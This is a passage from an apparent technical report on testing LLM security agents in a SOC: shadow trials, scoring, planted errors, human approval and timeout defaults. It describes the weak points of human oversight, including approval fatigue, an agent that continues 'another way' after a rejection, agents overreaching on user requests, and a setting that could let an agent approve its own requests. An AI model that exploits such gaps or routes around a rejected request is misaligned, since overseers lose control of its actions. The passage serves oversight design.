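A company can also test an agent by replaying past cases. Replay is quick and can include rare attacks from several years, and the company can repeat it whenever the agent changes. In their replay, Tsegai and colleagues let each agent search a working SIEM, the central system where a SOC collects and searches its logs.

The danger is that the agent finds out things nobody knew at the time of the alert. The most obvious leak is a ticket that still contains the analyst's closing notes. Another is a search without an end date. If the agent looks up all activity on a laptop this way, it may find the ransomware that ran two days after the alert.

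Results from outside services also change over time. In a real ticket described by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, the agent concluded that a web domain was malicious partly because 17 of 95 scanning engines had flagged it. Replaying the ticket a year later would return the count at the time of the replay, which might be much higher than when the domain was new. The model's training data may even include a published account of the attack.

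Past decisions can leak more subtly through their timing. Sophos's system is a statistical model, not an LLM agent, and it judges a new alert partly by how analysts have recently handled similar ones. If a replay made each decision available as soon as its alert appeared, the model would be using decisions that analysts had not yet made. For a test on public data, Turcotte and colleagues therefore delayed each label by 1 to 16 minutes. They also trained the model on older alerts and tested it on newer ones, because a random split would have revealed future attacks during training.

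Case selection can have the same effect. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running machine learning models on hospital records, points out that some test sets exclude patients based on facts that emerge only after the model has to decide. A SOC would make the same mistake if it replayed only cases with a confirmed verdict, because this would exclude cases that analysts never resolved, and the agent would face similar ones in real use.

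A live trial avoids these leaks because the future evidence doesn't exist yet. It also tests whether the agent receives its data properly. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) studied a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the model's predictions and kept them from the doctors. The model had scored 0.90 on past images, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.50 on new patients because it flagged all 523 kidneys.

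The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main problem was the file format. They had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNGs. After they converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on different patients, in which it scored 0.91. A security agent could fail just as completely if a log source renamed a field, and replaying old logs would not reveal the failure.

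A company can use replay to find faults cheaply and to cover rare attacks, then use a live trial to estimate how the agent will perform. It should report the two results separately. *AIMM* warns that the results of its live predictions are not directly comparable with those of its tests on past data, partly because the true answers become available differently.

### Scoring verdicts and actions

In the log entries above, the agent and the analyst reach the same verdict but choose different actions. The company should therefore score separately whether the verdict was right, whether any containment was necessary, and whether the agent chose a suitable action and target. For example, an agent can correctly identify an attack that another defense has already blocked, and then isolate the laptop unnecessarily.

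The agreement rate is especially misleading for containment because so few alerts need it. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 alerts need containment and the analysts contain exactly those 100. An agent that never contains anything agrees with the analysts on 99% of alerts. An agent that contains 90 of the 100, along with 110 harmless cases, agrees with them on only 98.8%.

| | Never contains | Contains 200 cases |
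|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless cases contained | 0 of 9,900 | 110 of 9,900 |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 98.8% |
| Precision | Undefined | 45% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | About 0.59 |

The agent that does nothing has the higher agreement rate. The active agent's 98.8% sounds almost perfect, yet 55% of its containments are wrongful.

Precision is the share of the agent's containments that were right, here 90 out of 200. Recall is the share of necessary containments that the agent would have made, here 90 out of 100. Precision is undefined for the idle agent because it made no containments.

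Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement rate for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The analysts contain 1% of cases and the active agent contains 2%. If they chose cases independently, both would contain 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the cases and both would leave alone 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9704. Observed agreement is 0.988, so kappa is (0.988 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704), or about 0.59. For the idle agent, observed and chance agreement are both 0.99, so kappa is 0.

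The same gap between agreement and kappa appears in real data. In *AStockArena* (2026), a study of financial agents, two sets of annotations gave the same label to 94.43% of 1,293 items. Because one label was common, chance alone would have produced 89.08% agreement, so kappa was only 0.49.

Kappa estimates can also be very uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of AI security risks with a ranking based on incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.20, but the 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement might have been no better than chance.

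Kappa gives the idle agent a low score, but it can't replace precision and recall because it counts wrongful and missed actions as equally bad. A third agent that contained 42 of the 100 attacks and no harmless cases would also have a kappa of about 0.59. It would miss 58 attacks and disrupt nobody, while the active agent would miss ten and disrupt 110 legitimate users or services. A company that used only kappa to decide whether to promote an agent would rate these two about the same.

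Each action class should also have its own scores. If 85 of the active agent's 150 laptop isolations are right but only five of its 50 account lockouts are, its precision is 57% for laptops and 10% for accounts.

An agent's precision can be much higher on a test set than in a real queue. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), researchers gave LLMs 100 alerts, half of them attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged all 50 attacks and 4 of the 50 harmless alerts, so 93% of the alerts it flagged were attacks. At the same error rates, in a queue of 10,000 alerts with 100 attacks, it would flag all 100 attacks and 792 harmless alerts, and its precision would fall to 11%. Newer models may make fewer errors, but their precision would also fall because attacks make up a smaller share of the queue than of the test set.

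### When the analysts are wrong

So far the example has assumed that the analysts are always right. If they are right 95% of the time, a perfect agent will agree with them only 95% of the time, because it will disagree whenever they make a mistake. A worse agent can agree with them more often. Suppose the analysts get 500 of the 10,000 alerts wrong, and an agent gets the same 500 wrong plus another 200. This agent is right 93% of the time but agrees with the analysts 98% of the time.

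An agent is more likely to share the analysts' errors if it learns from their past decisions. Sophos's system missed two security events entirely in six months, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both misses to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

When attacks are rare, even rare mistakes by the analysts can distort the results. Suppose the analysts miss ten of the 100 attacks and contain 50 harmless cases. They are still right about 99.4% of all alerts. A perfect agent contains the 100 attacks, while the analysts contain 140 cases, and 90 cases are in both groups. Measured against the analysts' decisions, the perfect agent has a precision of 90% and a recall of only 64%. The ten actions counted as wrong are its containment of the attacks that the analysts missed.

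Judging the disagreements corrects this, because the analysts and the perfect agent disagree on all 60 of the analysts' mistakes. But it does not reveal mistakes that both sides make. For the active agent, those would be among the 9,790 cases where neither it nor the analysts acted. If the judges review a random 5% of these cases and find one missed attack, the estimate for the whole group is about 20. That would bring the total to about 120 attacks and lower the agent's recall from 90% to 75%. An estimate based on a single finding is very rough.

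The company should also measure how often its analysts agree with each other. Published agreement rates for SOC analysts are hard to find. Microsoft says that differences in how people evaluate alerts can lead to inconsistent decisions, but gives no figures. The closest published evidence is a phishing-triage trial that included unaided analysts.

A company can measure how often its analysts agree by having two of them review the same few hundred alerts separately. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 90.5% of yes-or-no decisions. An agent that agreed with one of them 97% of the time would have to share some of that analyst's mistakes, because a perfect agent would agree only 95% of the time.

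The alerts should come from different shifts, since the agent's agreement rate with analysts might fall at night only because the analysts are tired. In *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises SOCs to monitor whether analysts complete fewer of the expected investigative steps as their shifts go on.

Where possible, a trial should compare the agent's decisions with what happened afterwards, as well as with the analysts' decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a shadow trial of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the model produced a list of 100 people at risk, while the existing system went on deciding who received help with rent. Only 12 people on the list received it. The model would have looked poor if judged by its agreement with those decisions. But 22 of the 100 used homelessness services within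 a year, and the existing system had missed 17 people who would have received help under the model.

A SOC can check whether a machine the agent would have isolated later turned out to be compromised. This works best when nobody acted, because an analyst who isolated the machine may have stopped the attack before it left clear proof.

### What shadow mode leaves untested

Judges can establish that the agent's decision to isolate a laptop was right, but not what would have happened if the agent had carried it out. In the example log, the agent decided at 10:02 and the analyst at 10:14. Acting 12 minutes earlier might have saved the company or made no difference. The harm that wrongful actions would have caused is also invisible, because the employees in the 110 harmless cases kept working. The company can call some of them and ask what they would have lost, though they may find it hard to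 say.

Medical researchers draw the same distinction. *AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI should be judged by its effect on patients' outcomes, and treats silent trials as useful preparation for experiments that measure this effect. The researchers who tested the homelessness model planned to follow their shadow trial with a randomized trial.

The analysts' actions also determine what the agent sees next. When an analyst disables a stolen account, the attacker may stop generating alerts from it. The agent then never has to deal with the consequences of its own choice. For example, if it had isolated a laptop and left the account alone, the attacker might still be active.

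Shadow mode can't reveal failures in execution, because nothing executes. The agent might propose isolating a laptop but give the wrong device name, lack a necessary permission, or send a command that never reaches the laptop. Shadow mode also doesn't show how an attacker would react. An attacker who notices that one laptop has gone offline might start encrypting the others immediately, which could make containing that laptop early worse than a coordinated containment later.

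Finally, a trial can only cover attacks that occur while it runs. If nobody steals an employee's password during those two months, the agent's record on disabling accounts may consist entirely of correct decisions to do nothing. This record is some evidence that the agent won't disable accounts needlessly, but no evidence that it will disable one when it should.

### Seeded attacks, exercises and test hosts

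A seeded attack is a harmless imitation of a real attack that the company runs on its own systems without notifying the agent or the analysts on duty. For example, a tester might sign in to a colleague's account from an unusual country, with the colleague's agreement, and set up a rule that forwards the colleague's mail. Since the company knows about each attack in advance, it can measure how often the agent, the analysts, or both miss one.

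Someone outside the trial has to know the schedule, because the analysts still have the authority to act and might shut down a real service in response. The company should also seed harmless events that resemble attacks, such as the bulk file migration in SecODD's example. Both kinds of imitation have to be realistic, because if the tester always uses a machine called "redteam-01", the agent may recognize the name instead of the attack.

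Seeded attacks can be used to measure recall, but they should be excluded when calculating precision. If the company added 100 of them to the queue of 10,000 and the active agent caught 90, its precision would appear to rise from 45% to 62%, even though the agent would be no better and would still make 110 wrongful containments.

Test networks allow a more controlled evaluation. Turcotte and colleagues tested their system on Sophos's own alerts and on public data from eight networks that researchers had attacked in a simulation lasting about three weeks. The labels for the public data came from records of the attacks, so they did not depend on what analysts had noticed. The system missed 9.03% of the attack alerts in this data, compared with a reported 1.36% in live use at Sophos. The alerts and settings differed too much to attribute the gap to the labels, but the live figure excludes any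 attacks that Sophos's analysts also missed.

Similarly, in medicine, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says developers must document stress tests with deliberately difficult images before their software moves beyond the silent stage. For a security agent, difficult cases might include a log source that stops working halfway through an attack, or an attacker who uses the same tools as the company's administrators.

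An exercise with a red team, a group that attacks the company with its permission, can show how an attacker might react to the agent's proposed containments. Analysts can carry out those containments during the exercise, and the red team can change its plan when, for example, it loses access to a laptop. However, an exercise reflects the habits of one team over a few days, and real attackers may behave differently.

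The company can let the agent act only on test hosts, which are spare machines set up like its ordinary ones but assigned to nobody. When the agent isolates one, a technician can check that the connection drops, that the release command restores it, and how long each step takes. The company should also test a laptop that is offline when the agent sends the command. These tests find failures in execution, but they can't measure the disruption to a person's work, because nobody is using the machines.

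### Published trials

No SOC appears to have published the design and results of a blinded shadow trial of an LLM agent. The most informative live figures come from Sophos's system, which processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them automatically. Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed. From their decisions, it calculated that the system wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts worth investigating (the false negative rate). Turcotte and colleagues estimate that this amounted to less than one alert a week per customer.

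Other SOCs could use the same sampling method to check an LLM agent. But Sophos's system already had authority to close alerts. It also made no containment decisions, so its record can't show how often an agent would isolate the wrong machine.

Field studies of LLMs have mostly measured whether analysts use them. Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent about fourteen months in the university SOC and found that controlled experiments were not feasible there. During the last four months, analysts could use the agent when they chose, read its reports and rewrite its instructions. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases where they used it. This shows that they found the output useful, but they could also have reused mistaken reports.

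One study analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) similarly notes that those counts don't directly measure the accuracy of the investigations.

Tests with known answers are often small or artificial. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a triage agent with read-only permissions and a full log of its decisions, much as a shadow trial would require. The agent classified all six test alerts correctly, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 75%. The alerts were synthetic, and the difference amounts to one attack that the rules missed.

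Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) randomly assigned 148 security professionals to investigate with or without Dropzone AI's agent, according to Dropzone, the vendor that commissioned the study. Those with the agent finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The study measured how well people worked with the agent's help, so it can't show what the agent would have decided alone.

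## Recommending actions for approval and what an approval proves

In recommend-only mode, the agent shows analysts the action it proposes, and the action happens only if one of them approves it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and other IT systems, separates the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. An agent that only has authority to propose can draft an order to isolate a laptop but cannot send it.

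An approved recommendation changes a live system, so this is the first stage at which a mistake by the agent can cut off an employee's access, if an analyst approves it.

### From proposal to action

The agent investigates as before, then writes an approval request. Software checks that the request fits one of the company's action classes and sends it to someone with authority over that class. The analyst can approve the request, edit it, reject it or ask for more evidence. After an approval, a separate program carries out exactly the action that the analyst saw. If the agent changes the target in the meantime, the program should demand a new approval. (If nobody answers, the approval timeout decides.)

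For laptop 2214, the example from the shadow trial, a request might look like this:

| Part | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Two detections within 30 minutes, each with a link to the original log entry |
| Target | Laptop 2214, which a payroll clerk uses; not on the list of excluded assets |
| Expected effect | The laptop loses every connection except the one to its security software, so the clerk cannot run payroll |
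| Uncertainty | Nobody has asked the clerk whether she started the program herself |
| Undo | Release command; automatic release after four hours |

Approval requests from coding agents often omit the action's expected effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about such agents and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command rather than what the command would do to the user's files. One command looked routine but ran a script that could have contained anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that technical users can often judge a raw command but other people typically can't. This matters in a SOC when a business manager must approve an action.

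The analyst also needs evidence the agent could not have made up. When Banstola and colleagues deployed an agent in a university SOC, analysts were unwilling to rely on search results it reported as text, even when the results were correct. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each web page the agent consulted. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the month before this change and on 105 in the two months after. The researchers also made other changes, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

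A screenshot proves that a lookup took place, but not that the agent drew the right conclusion from it. In one ticket, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading. The agent looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine, but it would not have shown whether the malware was on that computer.

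How best to express uncertainty is less clear. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how different displays of confidence affect analysts' decisions. A sentence about what the agent could not establish at least gives the analyst something to check, unlike a bare "87% confident". The company should also keep the agent's original wording, because analysts in the university SOC deleted its stated doubts from 26 of 108 tickets before filing them.

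### How a recommendation affects its own review

An approval is a less independent check than a match in shadow mode, partly because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model from software reliability that helps to show why this matters. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the machine makes an error in case $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the reviewer misses that error. The share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

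$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

The first term is the average error rate multiplied by the average miss rate. The second term is the covariance, which is positive when the machine and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer has an average miss rate of 20%. If their failures were unrelated, 2% of cases would end in an uncaught error. Now suppose a fifth of the cases are hard, and in those the agent is wrong 40% of the time and the reviewer would miss 60% of its errors. In the easy cases, the rates are 2.5% and 10%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 5% of cases now end in an uncaught error.

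Hard cases cause this problem even when the reviewer works alone. Showing the reviewer the agent's answer can make it worse, because the reviewer may adopt the agent's mistake. Ghanem proposes this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment of his own. The closest test in security is a randomized trial of a phishing agent.

### The phishing triage trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company, and each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious. They did not choose or approve any containment actions.

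Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93, 11 of which expert graders had judged malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see whether analysts would notice them. To plant a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible justification written for a harmless email. Each queue held one false negative, one false positive and 23 emails that the agent had judged correctly. The mix imitated an agent with a precision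 and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured internally. Bono told the Aware group that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and about 95% of the time when it called one benign.

Unaided analysts had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.79. On average, more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless. The Aware group did better when the agent was right, but not when it was wrong:

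| | Saw the agent's verdict | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized malicious emails, agent right | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Recognized harmless emails, agent right | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Accepted the planted false positive | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Missed the planted false negative | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. They were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a planted false positive, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. They were less careful with benign verdicts, so he sees little benefit in having people review them and favors letting the agent close those emails. Microsoft designed the product to work this way, leaving only the malicious reports open for an analyst. Bono calculates that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute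 if the agent made no mistakes. With more malicious emails and an agent that was 80% accurate, they would find 3.1 times as many.

The same figures can support keeping human review. Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict were far more likely to miss the attack than unaided analysts, but they still caught it 54% of the time. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80. Analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If the agent closes the other 20 itself, recall is 0.70, the figure Bono reports for this scenario. If analysts review those 20 instead, they catch about 11 more when they can see the agent's verdict and about 17 more when they can't.

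Bono compares the 0.70 with the control group's 0.79 and finds no significant difference after adjusting for experience. That comparison tests whether the agent with limited review does worse than unaided analysts, but not what reviewing the closed emails would add.

Reviewing the closed emails takes a lot of time. Bono's table gives the average times per email in seconds, but they match his total for the queue only if they are in minutes. On that reading, an analyst spends about 37 minutes on the 20 emails that the agent called benign and has a 54% chance of catching the one attack among them. That is more than an hour of work for each extra attack caught, and longer if attacks are rarer. An hour may be too much to spend on catching a crude scam but worth spending on an email that would have led to ransomware.

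The evidence against rubber-stamping is also weaker than it sounds. Each analyst saw only one planted false positive. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval for the difference from the control group of 13 percentage points lower to 25 points higher, so the verdict may have had a considerable effect. About half of the analysts in each group called the harmless email malicious. If that answer had automatically locked an account, about half of the planted errors would have led to wrongful lockouts.

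The trial also cannot show what share of the missed attacks was due to the verdict itself. In the Aware group's queue, the planted false negative always came after the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, and analysts may have relaxed by then. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order, but Bono does not report how that group did on the planted errors.

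Trusting the agent was also sensible under the trial's rules, even though such trust can make an analyst worse at catching the agent's mistakes. Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless email, and their pay depended on both score and speed. Compared with the control group, the Aware group gained about four points per queue by correctly identifying harmless emails and lost about 1.2 on the planted false negative.

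### Why a high acceptance rate is weak evidence

The acceptance rate is the share of an agent's recommendations that people approve. A SOC can calculate it easily, but it depends on the approvers as much as on the agent.

The clearest recent measurements come from outside security, where programmers approve the actions of coding agents. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

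In a more revealing test, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax, which reported Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most human approvals with that classifier, so independent researchers should repeat the test. SOC analysts may also be more suspicious than programmers, since looking for attacks is their job.

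If SOC analysts were as inattentive as those testers, the worse of two agents could have the higher acceptance rate. Suppose one agent is right in 80% of its recommendations and its approvers stop only 13.6% of its mistakes, so its acceptance rate is about 97%. Another agent is right 92% of the time and its approvers stop every mistake, so its acceptance rate is 92%. A company that required 95% acceptance before widening an agent's authority would give more authority to the first agent but not the second.

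People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may also reflect habit or pressure to deliver work. A SOC analyst with a long queue is under similar pressure, because approving takes one click and rejecting may mean redoing the investigation.

People can also approve too much before they have had time to tire. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for email, travel and banking. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that overreached, and spent about eight seconds on each of their 18 decisions.

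Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. 88% of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But 35% let it read private messages. Participants reported feeling in control whichever of the study's three permission systems they used, even though one system blocked clearly fewer unrequested actions than requiring approval for every action did. A SOC therefore can't rely on analysts' sense that they are checking properly.

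Easy cases raise the acceptance rate too. In the university SOC, analysts kept the agent's recommendation in 74 of 108 tickets (69%), but in 38 of those 74, the agent had found the alert benign and recommended doing nothing. When the agent did recommend an action, analysts kept it in only 36 of 70 tickets (51%). A company that counts "no action needed" as an accepted recommendation can reach a high rate without learning much about containment.

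Rejections don't always mean the agent was wrong, either. In two of the 34 tickets where analysts removed the recommendation, somebody had already taken the action. In seven tickets, the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign, but Banstola and colleagues considered only one of these a clear error by the agent. The other six were judgment calls, most about how much weight to give an internet address with a clean reputation.

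Analysts can also know things that the agent can't look up. The agent was often uncertain about a type of encrypted connection that looked suspicious on its own. The analysts closed 15 alerts about these connections as benign because they knew that students at the university often set them up. An approver without that knowledge, such as a new employee or an outside contractor, might have accepted the agent's recommendation.

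### Learning more from approvals

A company can find out how much the agent's recommendation influences analysts by asking them to record their own decision before they see it. Ghanem recommends this and cites earlier experiments in which it reduced people's reliance on a machine's answer. Suppose analysts do this in 200 cases, disagree with the agent in 30, and switch to its answer in 20 of those. If senior analysts then find that the agent was right in 12 of the 20, its recommendations corrected 12 decisions and spoiled eight, but all 20 would count as successes in the acceptance rate.

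The drawback is that the analyst has to investigate without the agent's help. One analyst in the university SOC said manual work typically takes 15 minutes per case, and at that rate 200 cases take 50 hours. The company can limit these investigations to a random sample and leave out urgent containments, where the delay could let an attack spread.

A company can measure how often approvers catch mistakes by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. It might send a request to isolate a laptop that is excluded from isolation, or a request that cites evidence from a different machine. The software must recognize these requests as tests and block the action if somebody approves it. A supervisor who isn't handling approvals keeps the test schedule and tells the analyst afterwards that the request was a test.

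The company should also plant missed actions, by recommending that an analyst close an alert from a seeded attack. Bono's trial suggests that analysts are especially likely to accept this kind of mistake. A test that plants only unnecessary isolations would not detect the problem.

Planted errors take up time that analysts could spend on real alerts, so the supervisor should suspend them during a serious incident. Too many may also lead analysts to reject good recommendations. Like seeded attacks, the errors have to be realistic, and the company has to leave them out of its acceptance figures.

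Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often it is wrong. If a separate check shows that 5% of an agent's recommendations are wrong and analysts reject only 1%, at least four out of five wrong recommendations are getting through. This comparison doesn't require planting errors, but someone has to establish the true error rate independently.

Logging edits and reasons for rejection makes the remaining decisions easier to interpret. If an analyst changes "isolate the laptop" to "block one address", the company should record an edit rather than an approval. Reasons for rejection could include that the verdict or target is wrong, the action is too drastic, or someone has already taken it. Microsoft's phishing agent has a field where analysts explain why they changed a verdict. The explanation goes into an audit record, but it affects the agent's later decisions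 only if the analyst chooses to teach the agent. Analysts should leave that option off during a trial so that the agent stays the same.

Requiring reasons only for rejections makes approval the quicker choice, which could worsen the problem the log is supposed to reveal. One solution is to ask for a short reason in both cases, such as the deciding piece of evidence, though busy analysts may still pick the first option on the list.

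The company also has to decide what a rejection forbids. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then continued another way. In a SOC, an agent whose request to isolate a laptop is rejected might ask to disable the employee's account instead. The software could block further requests to act against the same person or machine until new evidence arrives, though this could delay a better response to a real attack.

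One way to send analysts fewer requests, and so give them more time for each, is to ask for a single approval of a whole plan. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more opinions about how to do the work. In a SOC, an analyst could miss a drastic step among mild ones, such as when a request to block two addresses also disables an administrator's account, so the analyst should be able to reject each step separately.

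Finally, the company should check what happened after each approved action. For each isolation, someone records whether the laptop was compromised, whether the connection dropped, what work the employee lost and whether the release command succeeded. Shadow mode can't provide most of this information. The reviewers should also examine a sample of rejected recommendations, since some may have been right.

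This takes skilled people's time, and some cases will stay unresolved. Suppose analysts approve 100 isolations, and a later investigation finds 80 compromised laptops, 12 clean ones and eight that nobody can classify. The precision of the approved isolations is between 80% and 88%. Because the analysts approved all 100, the acceptance rate counts the 12 isolations that disconnected employees for no reason as successes.

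## What happens when nobody answers an approval request

An approval request may go unanswered because a small company has nobody on duty at night, or because a larger company's only analyst on duty is busy with another alert. When the approval timeout runs out, the software either acts or waits, depending on its preset default. A company should choose the timeout and the default separately for each action class, because the damage from waiting and the damage from a mistake both vary with the target.

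### From request to default

If the agent asks to isolate laptop 2214 at two in the morning, the software might handle the request like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Sends the request to the on-call analyst's phone |
| 02:05 | Sends a reminder |
| 02:10 | Escalates the request to a second approver |
| 02:15 | Reaches the deadline and applies the default |
| 02:15 | Records whom it contacted, that nobody answered and what it did |

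Splunk documents a similar sequence for Splunk SOAR, a product that runs scripted security procedures called playbooks. A request goes first to primary approvers, then to secondary approvers and finally to executives, and the time limit restarts at each stage. If any primary approver refuses, the action stops immediately.

Splunk lets a company require several approvals for one action. Cortex XSOAR, a competing product from Palo Alto Networks, counts only the first answer when a question goes to several people. Requiring more answers makes a request wait longer. If two analysts answer independently, each at a steady rate with an average wait of ten minutes, the first answer arrives after five minutes on average and the second after 15.

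Splunk also has an option that automatically approves an action when the user who starts it is one of its approvers. If a company turned this on and ran its agent under an approver's account, the agent could approve its own requests.

The record should distinguish a timeout default from a human decision. If the agent acts by default and the software logs an approval, the agent's acceptance rate rises even though nobody looked at the request. The agent appears to have made a mistake if it waits by default and the software logs a rejection.

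The company also has to decide what a late answer does. According to Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block*, a prompt stops working at its deadline, and anyone who opens it afterwards sees an explanation. This keeps someone from approving a laptop's isolation based on old evidence. But if the agent has already isolated the laptop because nobody answered, a late "no" should still release it.

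### Consent and veto windows

If nobody answers a request for consent, the action doesn't happen, but with a veto window it goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank made this distinction in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 5 of their ten levels of automation, a computer carries out an action if a person approves it. At level 6, it gives the person time to stop the action before it goes ahead, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

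An older version of Active Response, a service from the security monitoring company Rapid7, let customers use Slack to cancel a containment before it ran or make it run sooner. In the updated version, released in November 2023, Rapid7's analysts contain threats directly, except for users and machines on the customer's exclusion lists. Rapid7's *On demand response actions* tells customers to set up an undo action for each containment but doesn't mention a way to cancel one beforehand.

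A veto window provides oversight only if it is long enough for someone to respond. If answers take ten minutes on average and arrive at a steady rate, about 61% of five-minute windows will close before anyone answers. SecODD's audit includes an estimate of the probability that a qualified person can intervene in time, and a company could calculate this probability for each shift.

The approval request should state what the agent will do if nobody answers. An analyst who is used to requests that expire with no action taken may ignore one that lets the agent isolate a server after five minutes without a reply.

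### What the products do

By default, most documented products don't act if nobody answers, but the time they allow for an answer ranges from an hour to a week. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* gives defaults of 60 minutes for high-severity events, 12 hours for medium and 24 hours for low, so a high-severity request with three rounds of approvers can take about three hours to expire. Elastic, Trend Micro and Microsoft also leave the action undone. Palo Alto Networks' *Create a Communication Task* and Sophos' *MDR threat response* show how a customer can choose to have the action go ahead without an answer.

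| Product | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk SOAR, actions that need approval | Up to three rounds, 60 minutes each for high severity | The action expires |
| Elastic workflows | 24 hours by default | The approval step fails |
| Trend Micro Vision One | Seven days | The action expires |
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, "semi" automation | Seven days | The same as a rejection |
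| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSOAR, questions to users | The customer's choice | The customer can choose which answer applies |
| Sophos managed service, "Collaborate" mode | Until Sophos has tried to phone every contact | No action, unless the customer has ticked a box that lets Sophos act |

In an example from Palo Alto Networks, Cortex XSOAR sends a question every hour for six hours, then continues as though the answer were "Yes". These are illustrative settings, not factory defaults, but if a customer copied them for the question "Isolate this laptop?", the laptop would be isolated when nobody answered. Customers reach the default-answer setting through a checkbox, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Playbook Task Field Reference*. Without a time limit, a playbook may never reach a default answer. On the company's user forum, Josep complained that an unanswered question left a playbook waiting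 forever.

Sophos's staff decide on and carry out containments for customers in one of three modes. In "Notify Only" they take no action to contain a threat, and in "Authorize" they act first and inform the customer afterwards. "Collaborate" requires written permission for each response, but an optional checkbox lets Sophos switch to "Authorize" if no contact acknowledges its request. Under that wording, a contact who answers the phone and promises to call back may prevent the switch without approving anything. In its instructions for large organizations and for partner companies, Sophos instead says that under "Collaborate" it will act if it can't reach the contacts, and doesn't present this as optional.

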